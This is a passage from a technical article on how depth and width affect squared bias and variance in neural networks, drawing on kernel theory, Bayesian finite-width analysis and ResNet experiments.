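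These results also depend on the learning rates. If every layer of a tanh network uses the same rate, $1-c$ shrinks as $1/L$, and the prediction at a nearby test point approaches the training target. The same happens in a deep ReLU network if only the last layer trains, except that $1-c$ shrinks as $1/L^2$. Roberts and Yaida consider both choices inferior, since a network that predicts the training target at the test point can't fit a function that changes between the two inputs.

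In a linear network, depth does not change the angle between two inputs, so without added constants $c$ is the cosine of that angle at every depth. For inputs 60° apart, $c=0.5$, so equal targets of 1 give a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of $0.75K_0$. Linear networks can represent only linear functions, so on a nonlinear task they have squared bias that neither more depth nor more data can remove.

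### Many training points

The case of one training point makes very deep networks look better than they are. In the limit of unlimited depth, every pair of different inputs has the same ratio of $1/4$, so all $n$ training points have equal influence on a test prediction. Solving for the vector $a$ gives $1/(n+3)$ in every entry. The mean prediction and variance are then

$$m=\frac{1}{n+3}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{9K_0}{(n+3)^2}.$$

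Neither depends on the test input. Suppose that $K_0=1$ and that half of 100 training points have target 1 and half have target −1. The network fits all 100 points exactly, but its mean prediction is 0 at every new input, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is only 0.0008.

At large but finite depth, Xiao and colleagues find that the mean prediction for such balanced labels shrinks in proportion to $1/L$. Some shrinkage need not change the predicted class, because a prediction close to zero can still have the right sign. Hayou and colleagues tested the effect of depth on accuracy using MNIST. They computed the infinite-width prediction using 10,000 images and trained networks of ordinary width by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. Test accuracies for fully connected ReLU networks were as follows, where "chance" is about 10%.

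| Depth | Starting weights | Infinite-width prediction | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Well scaled | 96.64% | 97.05% |
| 3 | Too small | 96.57% | 97.11% |
| 30 | Well scaled | 96.95% | 97.55% |
| 30 | Too small | Chance | Chance |
| 300 | Well scaled | Chance | 98.14% |
| 300 | Too small | Chance | Chance |

The well-scaled infinite-width prediction is still good at depth 30 but has collapsed at depth 300, even though the trained network is more accurate at that depth than the shallower ones. The infinite-width theory therefore can't account for the success of very deep networks. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022), one reason is that the theory takes width to infinity before increasing depth, so its results don't apply when depth and width are comparable.

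St-Arnaud and colleagues show that infinitely wide networks can avoid the collapse. The output of a deep ReLU network still depends on its input if depth grows slowly enough with the number of training points and training stops at a suitable time. However, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), depth alone doesn't improve generalisation in fully connected networks in the kernel limit, because deeper kernels keep the spectral properties of shallow ones. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe the result behind this claim as holding for inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

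### Badly scaled starting weights

If the starting weights are too small, each layer makes different inputs more alike, and the differences shrink exponentially with depth. For example, if each layer halves the difference between two inputs in the kernel, 30 layers reduce it by a factor of about a billion. With one training point, $c$ tends to 1 and the network outputs $y_+$ for every input. The variance vanishes because each network's starting output is also the same for every input, so all networks trained this way make the same error wherever the target differs from $y_+$.

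If the weights of a tanh network are too large, each layer makes similar inputs less alike. As depth increases, $\Theta(x_+,x_+)$ grows exponentially while $\Theta(x_-,x_+)$ stays finite, so $c$ tends to 0. In this limit, the training point has no influence on the test prediction, which stays at its random initial value.

| Starting weights, unlimited depth | $c$ | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
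| Too small | 1 | $(y_+-y_-)^2$ | 0 |
| Well scaled (ReLU) | 1/4 | $(\tfrac14y_+-y_-)^2$ | $\tfrac{9}{16}K_0$ |
| Too large (tanh) | 0 | $y_-^2$ | $K_0$ |

With targets of 1 and −1, the squared bias is 4 when the initial weights are too small and 1 when they are too large. Roberts and Yaida present this as a form of bias–variance trade-off, in which shrinking the weights to remove variance makes the output inflexible. The trade-off depends on the scale of the initial weights and not on width, because every layer is infinitely wide.

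Xiao and colleagues add that, for larger training sets, the mean prediction of networks whose weights are too small does keep some dependence on the input if training runs to completion, even at unlimited depth. But the training time needed grows exponentially with depth, so a network that stops after any realistic number of steps has learned little more than the average training target. This is consistent with the chance-level accuracy at depth 30 in the MNIST experiment.

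Another experiment tested weights that were too large, using convolutional networks of ordinary width and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the weights were far too large, the networks classified every training image correctly but had a test accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing.

### Averaging over training sets

Averaging an infinitely wide network's prediction over its initial weights gives $a\cdot Y$, the prediction of kernel regression with the kernel $\Theta$. The sampling variance is the variance of this prediction across training sets.

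Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated the average error of kernel regression over training sets, using the replica method. They break the target into the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are independent patterns over the input space. Pattern $i$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and contributes $t_i^2$ to the target's mean square. With $n$ training points, the mean prediction contains a fraction $n\lambda_i/(n\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of pattern $i$, where $\kappa$ is a positive number that falls as $n$ grows. Averaged over test points, the squared bias is therefore

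$$B=\sum_i t_i^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+n\lambda_i}\right)^2 .$$

Every term falls as the training set grows, so squared bias always falls with more data. Patterns with large eigenvalues are the first to be learned. Subtracting $B$ from their formula for the total error gives the variance:

$$V=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(B+\sigma^2),\qquad \gamma=\sum_i\frac{n\lambda_i^2}{(\kappa+n\lambda_i)^2},$$

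where $\sigma^2$ is the label noise and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Without label noise, bias dominates exactly when $\gamma$ is below one half. With noise, variance can exceed squared bias at a smaller $\gamma$.

In the simplest example, the kernel has $N$ equal eigenvalues and there is no ridge penalty. The formulas then reduce to those for linear regression with $N$ parameters. With a target of variance 1 and $\sigma^2=0.1$, they give:

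| Training points per eigenfunction, $n/N$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the error, although squared bias nearly disappears. Any such rise must come from the variance, because squared bias can only fall. Canatar and colleagues saw such a rise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian kernel and label noise of variance 0.5. The error peaked as the training set grew, and measurements over 150 training sets showed that variance alone caused the peak. Their formula closely fitted the measured errors, which is good evidence for it, although its derivation isn't rigorous.

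### Both terms during training

Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, tracked squared bias and variance over training time in a particle physics problem. They fitted networks to parton distribution functions, which describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 25 and 20 tanh units, and were not lazy at first, because $\Theta$ changed a great deal before becoming nearly constant. Chiefa and colleagues froze the kernel at several stages of training, then used the exact solution for a constant kernel to calculate how newly initialised networks would train with it.

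They generated artificial data from a known function in three ways: with no noise, with one noisy data set shared by all networks, and with each network receiving its own extra noise on top of the shared noise.

| Data | Squared bias late in training | Variance late in training |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |
| Shared noise | Reaches a minimum, then rises | Falls towards zero |
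| Shared and separate noise | Reaches a minimum, then rises | Levels off above zero |

Shared noise affects squared bias because all the networks gradually fit the same errors. Separate noise makes the networks' predictions differ, so it raises variance and leaves squared bias almost unchanged. Variance also generally peaked partway through training, and the peak was lower and earlier when the frozen kernel came from a later stage.

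The influence of the starting output faded where there were data, as the infinite-width formula predicts. But when the networks received both the input and its logarithm, the starting output remained the main source of spread in the region without data, even late in training.

Chiefa and colleagues warn against treating equal squared bias and variance as a sign that training is complete. With noise-free data and the kernel frozen after 3,000 steps, the squared bias and variance curves crossed at about 1,000 steps and again after more than 10,000, but the fit was good only at the later crossing.

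## What does theory say about depth when width is finite?

In networks of finite width, hidden layers can raise or lower variance, depending on the task. The clearest result is that in deep linear networks, averaged over all the weights that fit the training data, width and depth affect variance but not squared bias. Finite width also makes newly initialised networks differ from one another, and these differences grow with the ratio of depth to width.

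### The proportional limit

In the infinite-width limit, the width grows while the training set stays the same size, whereas in the proportional limit, the width $N$ and the number of training examples $P$ grow together, with $P/N$ fixed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the infinite-width limit as a "solvable reference point" to which theorists add the effects of finite width.

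Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the proportional limit is more realistic because layer width and training set size are usually comparable in modern networks. The training set can also be much larger than the width. For example, a network with 1,000 units per layer trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits has $P/N=60$. The limit allows any finite $P/N$, but it keeps the number of layers fixed, so depth divided by width still goes to zero.

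### Averaging over all the weights that fit

Most calculations in this limit do not follow gradient descent. They give every setting $\theta$ of the weights a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big)^2-\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The first term penalises training error. The second comes from a Gaussian prior, which assumes that each weight is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ (the prior scale) before any data arrive. The posterior is the distribution of the weights given the training data. As the temperature $T$ goes to zero, only weights that fit the data exactly keep any probability, and among these, smaller weights are more probable. The mean prediction and variance below are averages over the posterior for one training set, so sampling variance counts as squared bias.

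For a linear model without hidden layers, the posterior gives the same predictions as gradient descent from random starts, because both leave the weights random in directions that the training inputs do not cover.

In networks with hidden layers, gradient descent and the posterior can differ. Gradient descent ends at one fit, which depends on the initial weights and the path taken, while the posterior includes every fit, however far it lies from typical initial weights. Li and Sompolinsky (2020) sampled from the posterior in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* by adding random noise to every gradient step and training until the initial weights no longer mattered.

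Li and Sompolinsky also compared their theory with gradient descent that stops early. In both, test error rose with width when the prior scale (in the theory) or the starting weights (in gradient descent) were large, and fell with width when they were small. They describe this agreement as qualitative. Zhang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *When Narrower Is Better*, go further and treat the posterior as the distribution of networks that early stopping produces. The comparison does not establish this equivalence, and they note that their bias and variance differ slightly from the usual definitions for gradient descent.

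### The result for deep linear networks

Li and Sompolinsky studied networks with $L$ hidden layers of $N$ linear units. They averaged out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. When the network has a single output, a shorter argument gives the same formulas.

Let the input have $d$ components, with $P<d$ so that an exact fit exists, and let the prior scale be 1. A linear network computes $f(x)=v\cdot x/\sqrt d$, where the vector $v$ combines all the layers. Before training, $v$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers multiplied by $\sqrt s$, where $s$ is a random scale shared by all its entries. Each hidden layer multiplies $s$ by the average of the squares of $N$ standard normal numbers.

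Now keep only the weights that fit the data. Let $v^*$ be the shortest vector that does so. Every other fit adds a component perpendicular to all the training inputs, and this component is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions. The average of $v$ is therefore $v^*$, whatever the value of $s$, while the spread around it is proportional to $s$. If $P_\perp$ is the projection onto the directions that the training inputs do not cover, then

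$$\text{squared bias}=\Big(\frac{v^*\cdot x}{\sqrt d}-t\Big)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=u^L\,\frac{\lVert P_\perp x\rVert^2}{d}.$$

The vector $v^*$ depends only on the training data, so width, depth and prior scale do not affect the squared bias. The fraction in the variance formula is the variance of a model with no hidden layers. Hidden layers multiply this variance by $u^L$, the typical value of $s$ among networks that fit the data.

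Two effects determine $u$. An average of many squared normal numbers is close to 1, which favours $u=1$ more strongly as $N$ grows. The training data favour a scale $u^L$ close to

$$r=\frac{\lVert v^*\rVert^2}{P},$$

and do so more strongly as $P$ grows. Li and Sompolinsky call $r$ the mean squared readout. It measures how large the weights must be to fit the data. The most probable value of $u$ balances the two effects:

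$$1-u=\frac{P}{N}\Big(1-\frac{r}{u^L}\Big).$$

If the targets came from a random linear model with standard normal weights, $r$ would be about 1. The solution is then $u=1$, and hidden layers make no difference.

### How depth and width change the variance

With $P/N=0.5$ and one hidden layer, the equation becomes $u^2-0.5u-0.5r=0$, which gives $u=0.81$ for $r=0.5$ and $u=1.28$ for $r=2$. With more layers, the variance factor $u^L$ moves further from 1.

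| Hidden layers | Variance factor, $r=0.5$ | Variance factor, $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.79 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Depth lowers variance when the task needs small weights and raises it when the task needs large ones. In both columns, the factor approaches $r$. A deep network can reach a total scale of $r$ by changing each layer's scale slightly, and many slight changes are far more probable under the prior than one large change.

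Making the layers narrower has a similar effect. With three hidden layers, the factors are:

| $P/N$ | Variance factor, $r=0.5$ | Variance factor, $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (infinite width) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 1.95 |

Extra width therefore lowers variance if $r$ is above 1 and raises it if $r$ is below 1. There is no peak at an intermediate width, because these networks can fit the training data at every width.

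Doubling every target multiplies $r$ by four, so the two columns could describe the same task in different units. At infinite width, variance over the weights does not depend on the targets, so doubling them would quadruple squared bias and leave variance unchanged. With three hidden layers and $P/N=0.5$, variance more than doubles, and with unlimited depth it quadruples.

For example, suppose that the inputs spread equally in all directions, the target is linear and free of noise, and there are half as many training examples as input dimensions. Averaged over test points, squared bias is then $r/2$ and variance is $u^L/2$. For $r=0.5$, squared bias is 0.25, while variance falls from 0.50 with no hidden layers to 0.33 with three and 0.25 with unlimited depth. For $r=2$, squared bias is 1.00, while variance rises from 0.50 to 0.77 and then 1.00 at the same depths. Depth brings the two averages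 closer together but never reverses their order, although it can do so at a single test point. If squared bias there is 0.09 and variance without hidden layers is 0.10, one hidden layer with $r=0.5$ lowers the variance to 0.081.

### Other prior scales

For a general prior scale, the equation for $u$ is

$$1-\frac{u}{\sigma^2}=\frac{P}{N}\Big(1-\frac{r}{u^L}\Big),\qquad r=\frac{\lVert v^*\rVert^2}{\sigma^2P}.$$

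At infinite width, $u=\sigma^2$, so the variance factor is $\sigma^{2L}$. As depth increases, this factor shrinks to zero if $\sigma<1$, stays at 1 if $\sigma=1$, and grows exponentially if $\sigma>1$.

Finite width makes the exact choice of $\sigma$ less critical. With $P$ training examples and $N$ units per hidden layer, variance approaches a finite, nonzero value as depth grows if $\sigma^2(1-P/N)<1$. This condition always holds when there are fewer units per layer than training examples. Li and Sompolinsky give the example of $\sigma=1.35$, for which each hidden layer of an infinitely wide network multiplies the variance by 1.82. With $P/N=0.4$, the variance still grows without limit, but only by a factor of about 1.09 per layer in very deep networks. With $P/N=0.5$, it levels off.

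The prior scale also determines whether wider networks have lower test error. Squared bias doesn't change with width, so test error changes only through the variance. Li and Sompolinsky show that error falls with width if $\lVert v^*\rVert^2/P$ is greater than $\sigma^{2(L+1)}$, and rises if it is smaller.

### Limits of the linear result

The claim that squared bias does not depend on depth holds only if the networks fit the training data exactly. At a positive temperature $T$, the posterior also includes networks that miss the training targets slightly, and the mean prediction is that of ridge regression with penalty $T/u^L$. Depth and width then also change squared bias, because they change the penalty. For example, if $u^L$ were 0.67, the penalty would be about 1.5 times as large as with no hidden layers.

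The result also requires fewer training examples, $P$, than input dimensions, $d$. If $P$ exceeds $d$, a linear network generally can't fit the data exactly. All the best fits make the same predictions, so as the temperature goes to zero, the variance also goes to zero and all the error above label noise is squared bias. When the training inputs are independent random numbers and the labels are noisy, squared bias diverges as $P$ approaches $d$, while variance vanishes. In calculations that also average over training sets, this peak counts as variance.

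For a network with several outputs, such as a classifier, Li and Sompolinsky find a separate factor for each of several combinations of outputs. Depth can lower the variance of one combination and raise that of another, so total error need not rise or fall steadily with depth.

### ReLU networks

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) identifies this property as the basis for extending the linear theory to ReLU networks. The extension replaces the linear kernel with the infinite-width ReLU kernel of the same depth and multiplies the variance by a single factor, as before. It predicts that squared bias does not depend on width. Squared bias can still vary with depth because the ReLU kernel does.

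The extension is a guess, supported by simulations rather than a derivation. Li and Sompolinsky first tested ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using 100 training examples. One task was to learn a noisy linear function, and the other was to tell MNIST zeros from ones. Squared bias stayed constant as width varied and matched the predicted value. Variance also closely matched the theory, even with only about ten hidden units. The theory still held with 200 examples and 100 input dimensions, where a linear network could not have fitted the data.

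The theory did not predict the peak in simulated error near the interpolation threshold, where a network has about as many weights as training examples. With 300 examples and 20 input dimensions, a one-hidden-layer network reaches this threshold at about 15 units. The predictions were accurate only for wider networks.

The theory agreed reasonably well with simulations of networks with one to five hidden layers, and clearly better than the infinite-width formulas did, but the agreement broke down with more layers. Li and Sompolinsky expected this failure, because rescaling can't restore the information about inputs that very deep ReLU kernels lose at infinite width. They argue that in deep networks of finite width, the kernel's shape must change as well as its overall size. The simulations therefore support the theory for networks of moderate depth that are comfortably over-parameterised,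 but not for very deep ones.

### One hidden layer with other nonlinearities

*A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) derives a formula for the error of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. At zero temperature, squared bias again does not depend on width, nor does it depend on $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty on the last layer's weights. Variance depends on both, and falls as $1/\sqrt\lambda$ when the penalty is strong.

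The linear theory gives the same rate. If the last layer's weights have prior variance $1/\lambda$, the equation for $u$ becomes $1-\lambda u=(P/N)(1-r/u)$. For large $\lambda$, this reduces to $\lambda u^2\approx rP/N$, so $u$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. At infinite width, $u$ is $1/\lambda$. Making an already strong penalty 100 times as strong therefore cuts variance by a factor of about 10 at finite width, compared with 100 at infinite width. The reduction is smaller at finite width because the network must still fit the data, and it can't do so with very small weights.

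The 2022 paper also links these networks to Student's $t$-processes. These are random functions that resemble Gaussian ones but produce extreme values more often, as happens when the overall scale is uncertain.

*Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) tests the one-hidden-layer theory on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using networks with erf, a smooth S-shaped activation. The experiments varied the temperature, the strength of the priors, the width and the size of the training set. They indicate that finite width in these networks mainly multiplies the infinite-width kernel by a single number, as the theory assumes.

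Hidden units can learn about the task even when squared bias stays constant. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) shows that the hidden features of these networks change in ways that depend on the labels, while the mean prediction keeps its infinite-width form apart from a change in the effective temperature. At zero temperature, the change in features does not reduce the network's squared bias.

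### Branching networks

If a network combines several kernels, finite width can change their relative weights, which changes squared bias. Zhang and Sompolinsky studied networks whose output is the sum of several parallel branches, which resemble the paths of different depths through a residual network (one with connections that skip layers). Each branch was linear, with one hidden layer of width $N$, and processed data on a graph by averaging information over a different distance between nodes.

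Each branch $b$ has its own kernel $K_b$ and scale $u_b$, and the network's kernel is proportional to $\sum_b u_bK_b$. The mean prediction depends on the relative sizes of the $u_b$, because only a factor common to all branches cancels. At infinite width all the $u_b$ are equal, so every branch gets the same weight regardless of how useful it is. In narrow networks, each $u_b$ adapts to the task.

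Suppose one training point and one test point both have target 1. The similarity between them is 0.9 in branch A's kernel and 0.1 in branch B's, and each kernel gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself. If the branches have equal scales, the mean prediction at the test point is 0.5 and the squared bias is 0.25. If branch A's scale is three times B's, the mean prediction is $(3\times0.9+0.1)/4=0.7$ and the squared bias falls to 0.09.

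Zhang and Sompolinsky prove that a network can recover the relative strengths of the branches in the network that generated its targets when its width is much smaller than the number of training examples. In their simulations, networks of width 4 recovered them closely, whereas in networks of width 1,024 the two branches had nearly equal strength. Squared bias rose with width. For small prior scales, variance fell with width, so there was a trade-off between bias and variance.

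In practice, variance can hide the benefit of narrow layers. On Cora, a dataset of linked scientific papers, squared bias again rose with width, but variance usually determined the total error. The same was true of residual networks on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sompolinsky suggest averaging several networks to reduce the variance and make the lower bias visible. They also note that their networks train almost lazily, with little change in their features, and that narrow layers might not reduce bias when features change more.

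### Kernels that adapt to the data

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, dispute that the mean prediction keeps its infinite-width form. Their networks divide the sum over the last hidden layer by $N$ instead of the standard $\sqrt N$. The initial output then shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, and the network can fit the targets only if its features change substantially, so it learns features even at infinite width.

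In this limit, the trained network still predicts by kernel regression, but its kernel depends on the training inputs and targets. Lauditi and colleagues calculate one such kernel for the posterior and another for gradient descent with weight decay. The mean prediction differs from the lazy one, so squared bias can differ too. With the training set fixed, networks with different random initialisations all learn the same function, so initialisation variance is zero and only sampling variance remains.

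To test the theory, they trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The adaptive kernels matched its test predictions well, but the kernel from before training did not. On benchmark datasets, the adaptive kernels also had lower test loss than lazy ones. With gradient descent, the trained network's predictions followed the kernel formula only when training included weight decay.

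These results do not contradict the proportional-limit theory, because the networks differ in the scale of their output. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* restricts its conclusions to standard scaling. The order of the limits also differs, since Lauditi and colleagues hold the training set fixed as width grows. Whether hidden layers can reduce squared bias by adapting to the task therefore depends on the network's scaling, width and depth.

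### Depth divided by width

The proportional limit keeps depth fixed as width grows, so it leaves out effects that depend on the ratio of depth to width. In a book that grew out of work with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida calculate these effects by writing the distribution of trained outputs as a series in $1/N$ and keeping the first correction to the infinite-width result. Relative to that result, the correction is proportional to depth divided by width.

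Deep linear networks show where the ratio comes from. Before training, let $q_\ell$ be the average squared signal in layer $\ell$ for one input, relative to its mean over random starts. Going through a layer multiplies the signal by an average of $N$ squared normal numbers, whose own mean square is $1+2/N$. The fluctuations multiply from layer to layer, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(q_\ell)=\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^{\ell}-1\approx\frac{2\ell}{N},$$

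where the approximation holds if $\ell$ is much smaller than $N$. The standard deviation of $q_\ell$ measures how much the signal varies from one random start to the next.

| Width | Layer | Layer divided by width | Standard deviation of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 250% |

The two middle rows agree because only the ratio of depth to width matters. When depth equals width, a few networks have very large signals and most have weak ones, so the mean of $q_\ell$ is 1 but the median is only about 0.37. Roberts and Yaida conclude that such networks are of little practical use, because signals grow too large from some initialisations and die away from others, even when the weights have the correct average scale.

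These figures describe networks before training, so they are not test variances. To estimate their effect roughly, suppose that training changes a linear network only in directions that the training inputs cover. Each network then keeps its random starting scale in the other directions. The average variance over starts is the same as in a wide network, but when depth equals width, about a tenth of the networks account for more than half of it. An experimenter who trained only a few networks would usually miss these and underestimate the variance.

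For nonlinear networks, Roberts and Yaida distinguish three cases by the ratio of depth to width. When the ratio is close to zero, the infinite-width formulas are accurate and features do not change during training. When it is small but not negligible, adding the first correction to those formulas is enough, and this correction includes feature learning and the differences between networks with different random starts. When the ratio is much larger than 1, these differences are so large that no simple description of a typical network exists.

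Roberts and Yaida call depth "a double-edged sword" because the ratio of depth to width controls both feature learning and random fluctuations. A moderately deep network can adapt its features to the task, which could reduce squared bias, but each further layer makes the result depend more on the random initial weights. Roberts and Yaida therefore expect an optimal ratio, which they estimate with information theory rather than by calculating squared bias and variance on test data. They find that residual connections raise this optimal ratio, so a residual network can be deeper for its width before fluctuations become a problem.

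## Which term dominates in trained shallow and deep networks?

In the residual image classifiers that researchers have measured, squared bias exceeds variance at every depth tested. Adding layers usually lowers squared bias more than it raises variance, if the deeper networks still train well. However, few experiments have varied depth at a fixed width, and extra layers also change the number of parameters and how hard the network is to train.

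Either bias or variance can dominate in shallow networks. Variance was larger than bias in the 1992 experiment with five hidden units and some ambiguous labels. When Yang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 10,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, variance was so small that its peak did not raise the total error.

### Fully connected networks, 2018

Neal and colleagues varied the depth of fully connected networks at a fixed width. They trained every network to a training loss of 0.00005, at which each classified the whole training set correctly. Very deep networks are hard to train because signals and gradients can grow or shrink from layer to layer, so they compared three designs.

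The first was a plain network. The second had skip connections, which add the input of every pair of layers to that pair's output. The third used starting weights with dynamical isometry. A network stretches small changes in the input by different factors in different directions, and dynamical isometry means that all these factors are close to 1 at the start of training. An older recipe only sets the mean of the squared factors to about 1. That mean can be 1 even if one squared factor is 100 and 99 others are zero, in which case almost all differences between inputs would disappear before reaching the output.

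| Design | Squared bias as depth grows | Variance as depth grows | Error rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No steady fall | Rises roughly linearly | Lowest at 3 layers |
| Skip connections | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises | Lowest at 21 layers |
| Dynamical isometry | Falls steadily | Rises slowly | Rises by about 0.1% from 25 to 200 layers |

Plain networks with more than 20 layers took very long to reach the target loss. Neal and colleagues concluded that training problems distorted the results for the first two designs, and they regard the third as the best test of depth. They reason partly that squared bias should fall as a network gains capacity, so a bias curve that doesn't fall is a sign of a confound. This criterion is weak because it would also reject a network in which depth really did raise squared bias. Earlier studies do independently support their choice,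 having found that dynamical isometry helps very deep networks reach a low test error.

Finite-width theory may explain why variance rose roughly linearly with depth in the plain networks. At a fixed width, the random differences in signal size between newly initialised networks also grow about linearly with depth. Dynamical isometry removes these differences in a linear network, and variance rose only slowly in the networks that used it. Unstable signals may therefore have caused much of that rise in the plain networks. Testing this would require separate estimates of initialisation variance and sampling variance at each depth, which Neal and colleagues did not report.

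### Residual networks, 2020

Yang and colleagues compared ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50, which have 18, 34 and 50 layers, over a range of widths. The standard ResNet50 is built from three-layer blocks, so they replaced these with the two-layer blocks used in the other two networks. They used the same data and estimation method as in their width experiments on ResNet34, and trained every network for 500 passes through the data with the same learning rates.

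Deeper networks had lower squared bias and higher variance. Variance differed by only about 0.01, which was small compared with the changes in squared bias, so test error usually fell with depth. Squared bias remained the larger term. Label noise can't explain the differences in measured squared bias, because the test labels were the same for all the networks.

The 0.01 rise in variance with depth is small but probably not random error. Repeated variance estimates by Yang and colleagues differed by only about 3%, which is less than 0.01 for any variance below 0.3.

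Squared bias fell with depth except among the widest networks, where ResNet50 had slightly higher squared bias than the two shallower networks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a wide ResNet50 without its usual three-layer blocks. They also compared networks of 26, 38 and 50 layers that all used three-layer blocks, and again found lower squared bias and higher variance in the deeper ones. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on one type of block.

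### Networks of up to 100 layers

Yang and colleagues suggested that adding depth might help only up to a point, beyond which variance rises by more than squared bias falls. Later that year, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, found such a point in the total error. Using nearly the same training procedure, they trained ResNets of 10 to 100 layers. At widths of 16, 32 and 64, the networks reached almost zero training loss, and test loss fell with depth and then rose. At width 8, training loss had not reached zero even in the deepest networks, and test loss levelled off instead of clearly rising.

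The experiment does not show which term caused the rise, because Nichani and colleagues did not split the ResNets' error into squared bias and variance. Variance could have risen faster than squared bias fell, or squared bias could have started to rise.

Nichani and colleagues argue that the rise comes from the capacity of very deep networks, not from problems with training, since all these networks fitted the training data. That argument is incomplete, because a network can reach a low training loss and still generalise worse as a result of how it trained. The three designs in the 2018 experiment also fitted their training data to the same loss, yet their test errors changed very differently with depth.

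A second experiment avoids this problem. Nichani and colleagues calculated the predictions of infinitely wide convolutional networks directly from their kernels, using 250 photographs of aeroplanes and 250 of trucks. Test loss again fell and then rose with depth. The calculation uses no random starting weights or gradient descent, so the rise must come from squared bias or sampling variance rather than initialisation variance or failed training. However, this result may not explain the ResNets, because very deep kernels lose information about their inputs in ways that trained networks can avoid.

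### What else changes with depth

At the same width, a ResNet34 has about 1.9 times as many weights as a ResNet18. With 16 filters in the first group of layers, the ResNet34 has roughly 1.3 million weights and the ResNet18 has 0.7 million. A ResNet18 would need 22 filters in that group to match the ResNet34's count. Width also affects bias and variance, so a comparison at equal width shows what extra layers do to a given network, but not whether the added parameters would have been more useful in wider layers. In the networks that Nichani and colleagues trained, the number of weights grows about twelvefold from 10 to 100 layers.

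A ResNet has four groups of layers, each working on a coarser version of the image than the one before. To build networks deeper than 30 layers, Nichani and colleagues added every new block to the third group. They found that adding blocks there gave a higher test loss than adding them to the first group. The depth with the lowest test loss may therefore depend on where the layers are added.

**Trainability.** Deeper networks train well from a narrower range of starting weights. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) trained fully connected networks with 300 units per layer and 200 to 500 layers for ten passes through part of MNIST. As depth increased, fewer combinations of initial scales for the weights and bias parameters led to high training accuracy. A starting scale that suits the shallowest network in a comparison may therefore fail in the deepest one, which would raise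 the deepest network's squared bias if all its trained copies failed in the same way.

**Training time and training loss.** Neal and colleagues trained to a fixed loss, so their deeper plain networks trained for longer. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data, so their networks could end with different training losses. An experiment usually can't hold both training time and training loss constant. Which one is fixed matters most when training is slow, as it may have been for the widest ResNet50.

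The same learning rate may not suit networks of different depths. In a well-scaled, infinitely wide ReLU network, the tangent kernel of an input with itself is proportional to depth, so a gradient step of a given size changes the output of a 50-layer network about 2.8 times as much as that of an 18-layer one. The ratio will be different in a ResNet, but Yang and colleagues used the same learning rates at every depth. In the 2018 width experiments on small datasets, using one step size for all networks changed the shape of both curves.

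These confounds make the size of the depth effect uncertain. Its direction is better supported, since squared bias fell and variance rose with depth in ResNets with two kinds of block and in fully connected networks with dynamical isometry.

### How extra layers can lower squared bias

The squared bias of fully connected linear networks does not depend on depth when predictions are averaged over all the weights that fit the training data. Every such network represents a linear function, and extra layers do not change the average fit. Neither fact carries over to nonlinear networks.

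Extra nonlinear layers let a network represent more complicated functions. For example, two ReLU units can compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying this function ten times in a row takes 20 hidden units and gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units for the same zigzag.

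An over-parameterised network can already fit its training data, so its squared bias also depends on which of the many exact fits it tends to learn. Depth can change this too. Suppose that an input has two components and the target is the first one. There is one training point, with input $(1,1)$ and a label equal to 1 plus noise of variance 0.1. Kernel regression uses

$$K(x,x')=a\,x_1x_1'+x_2x_2',$$

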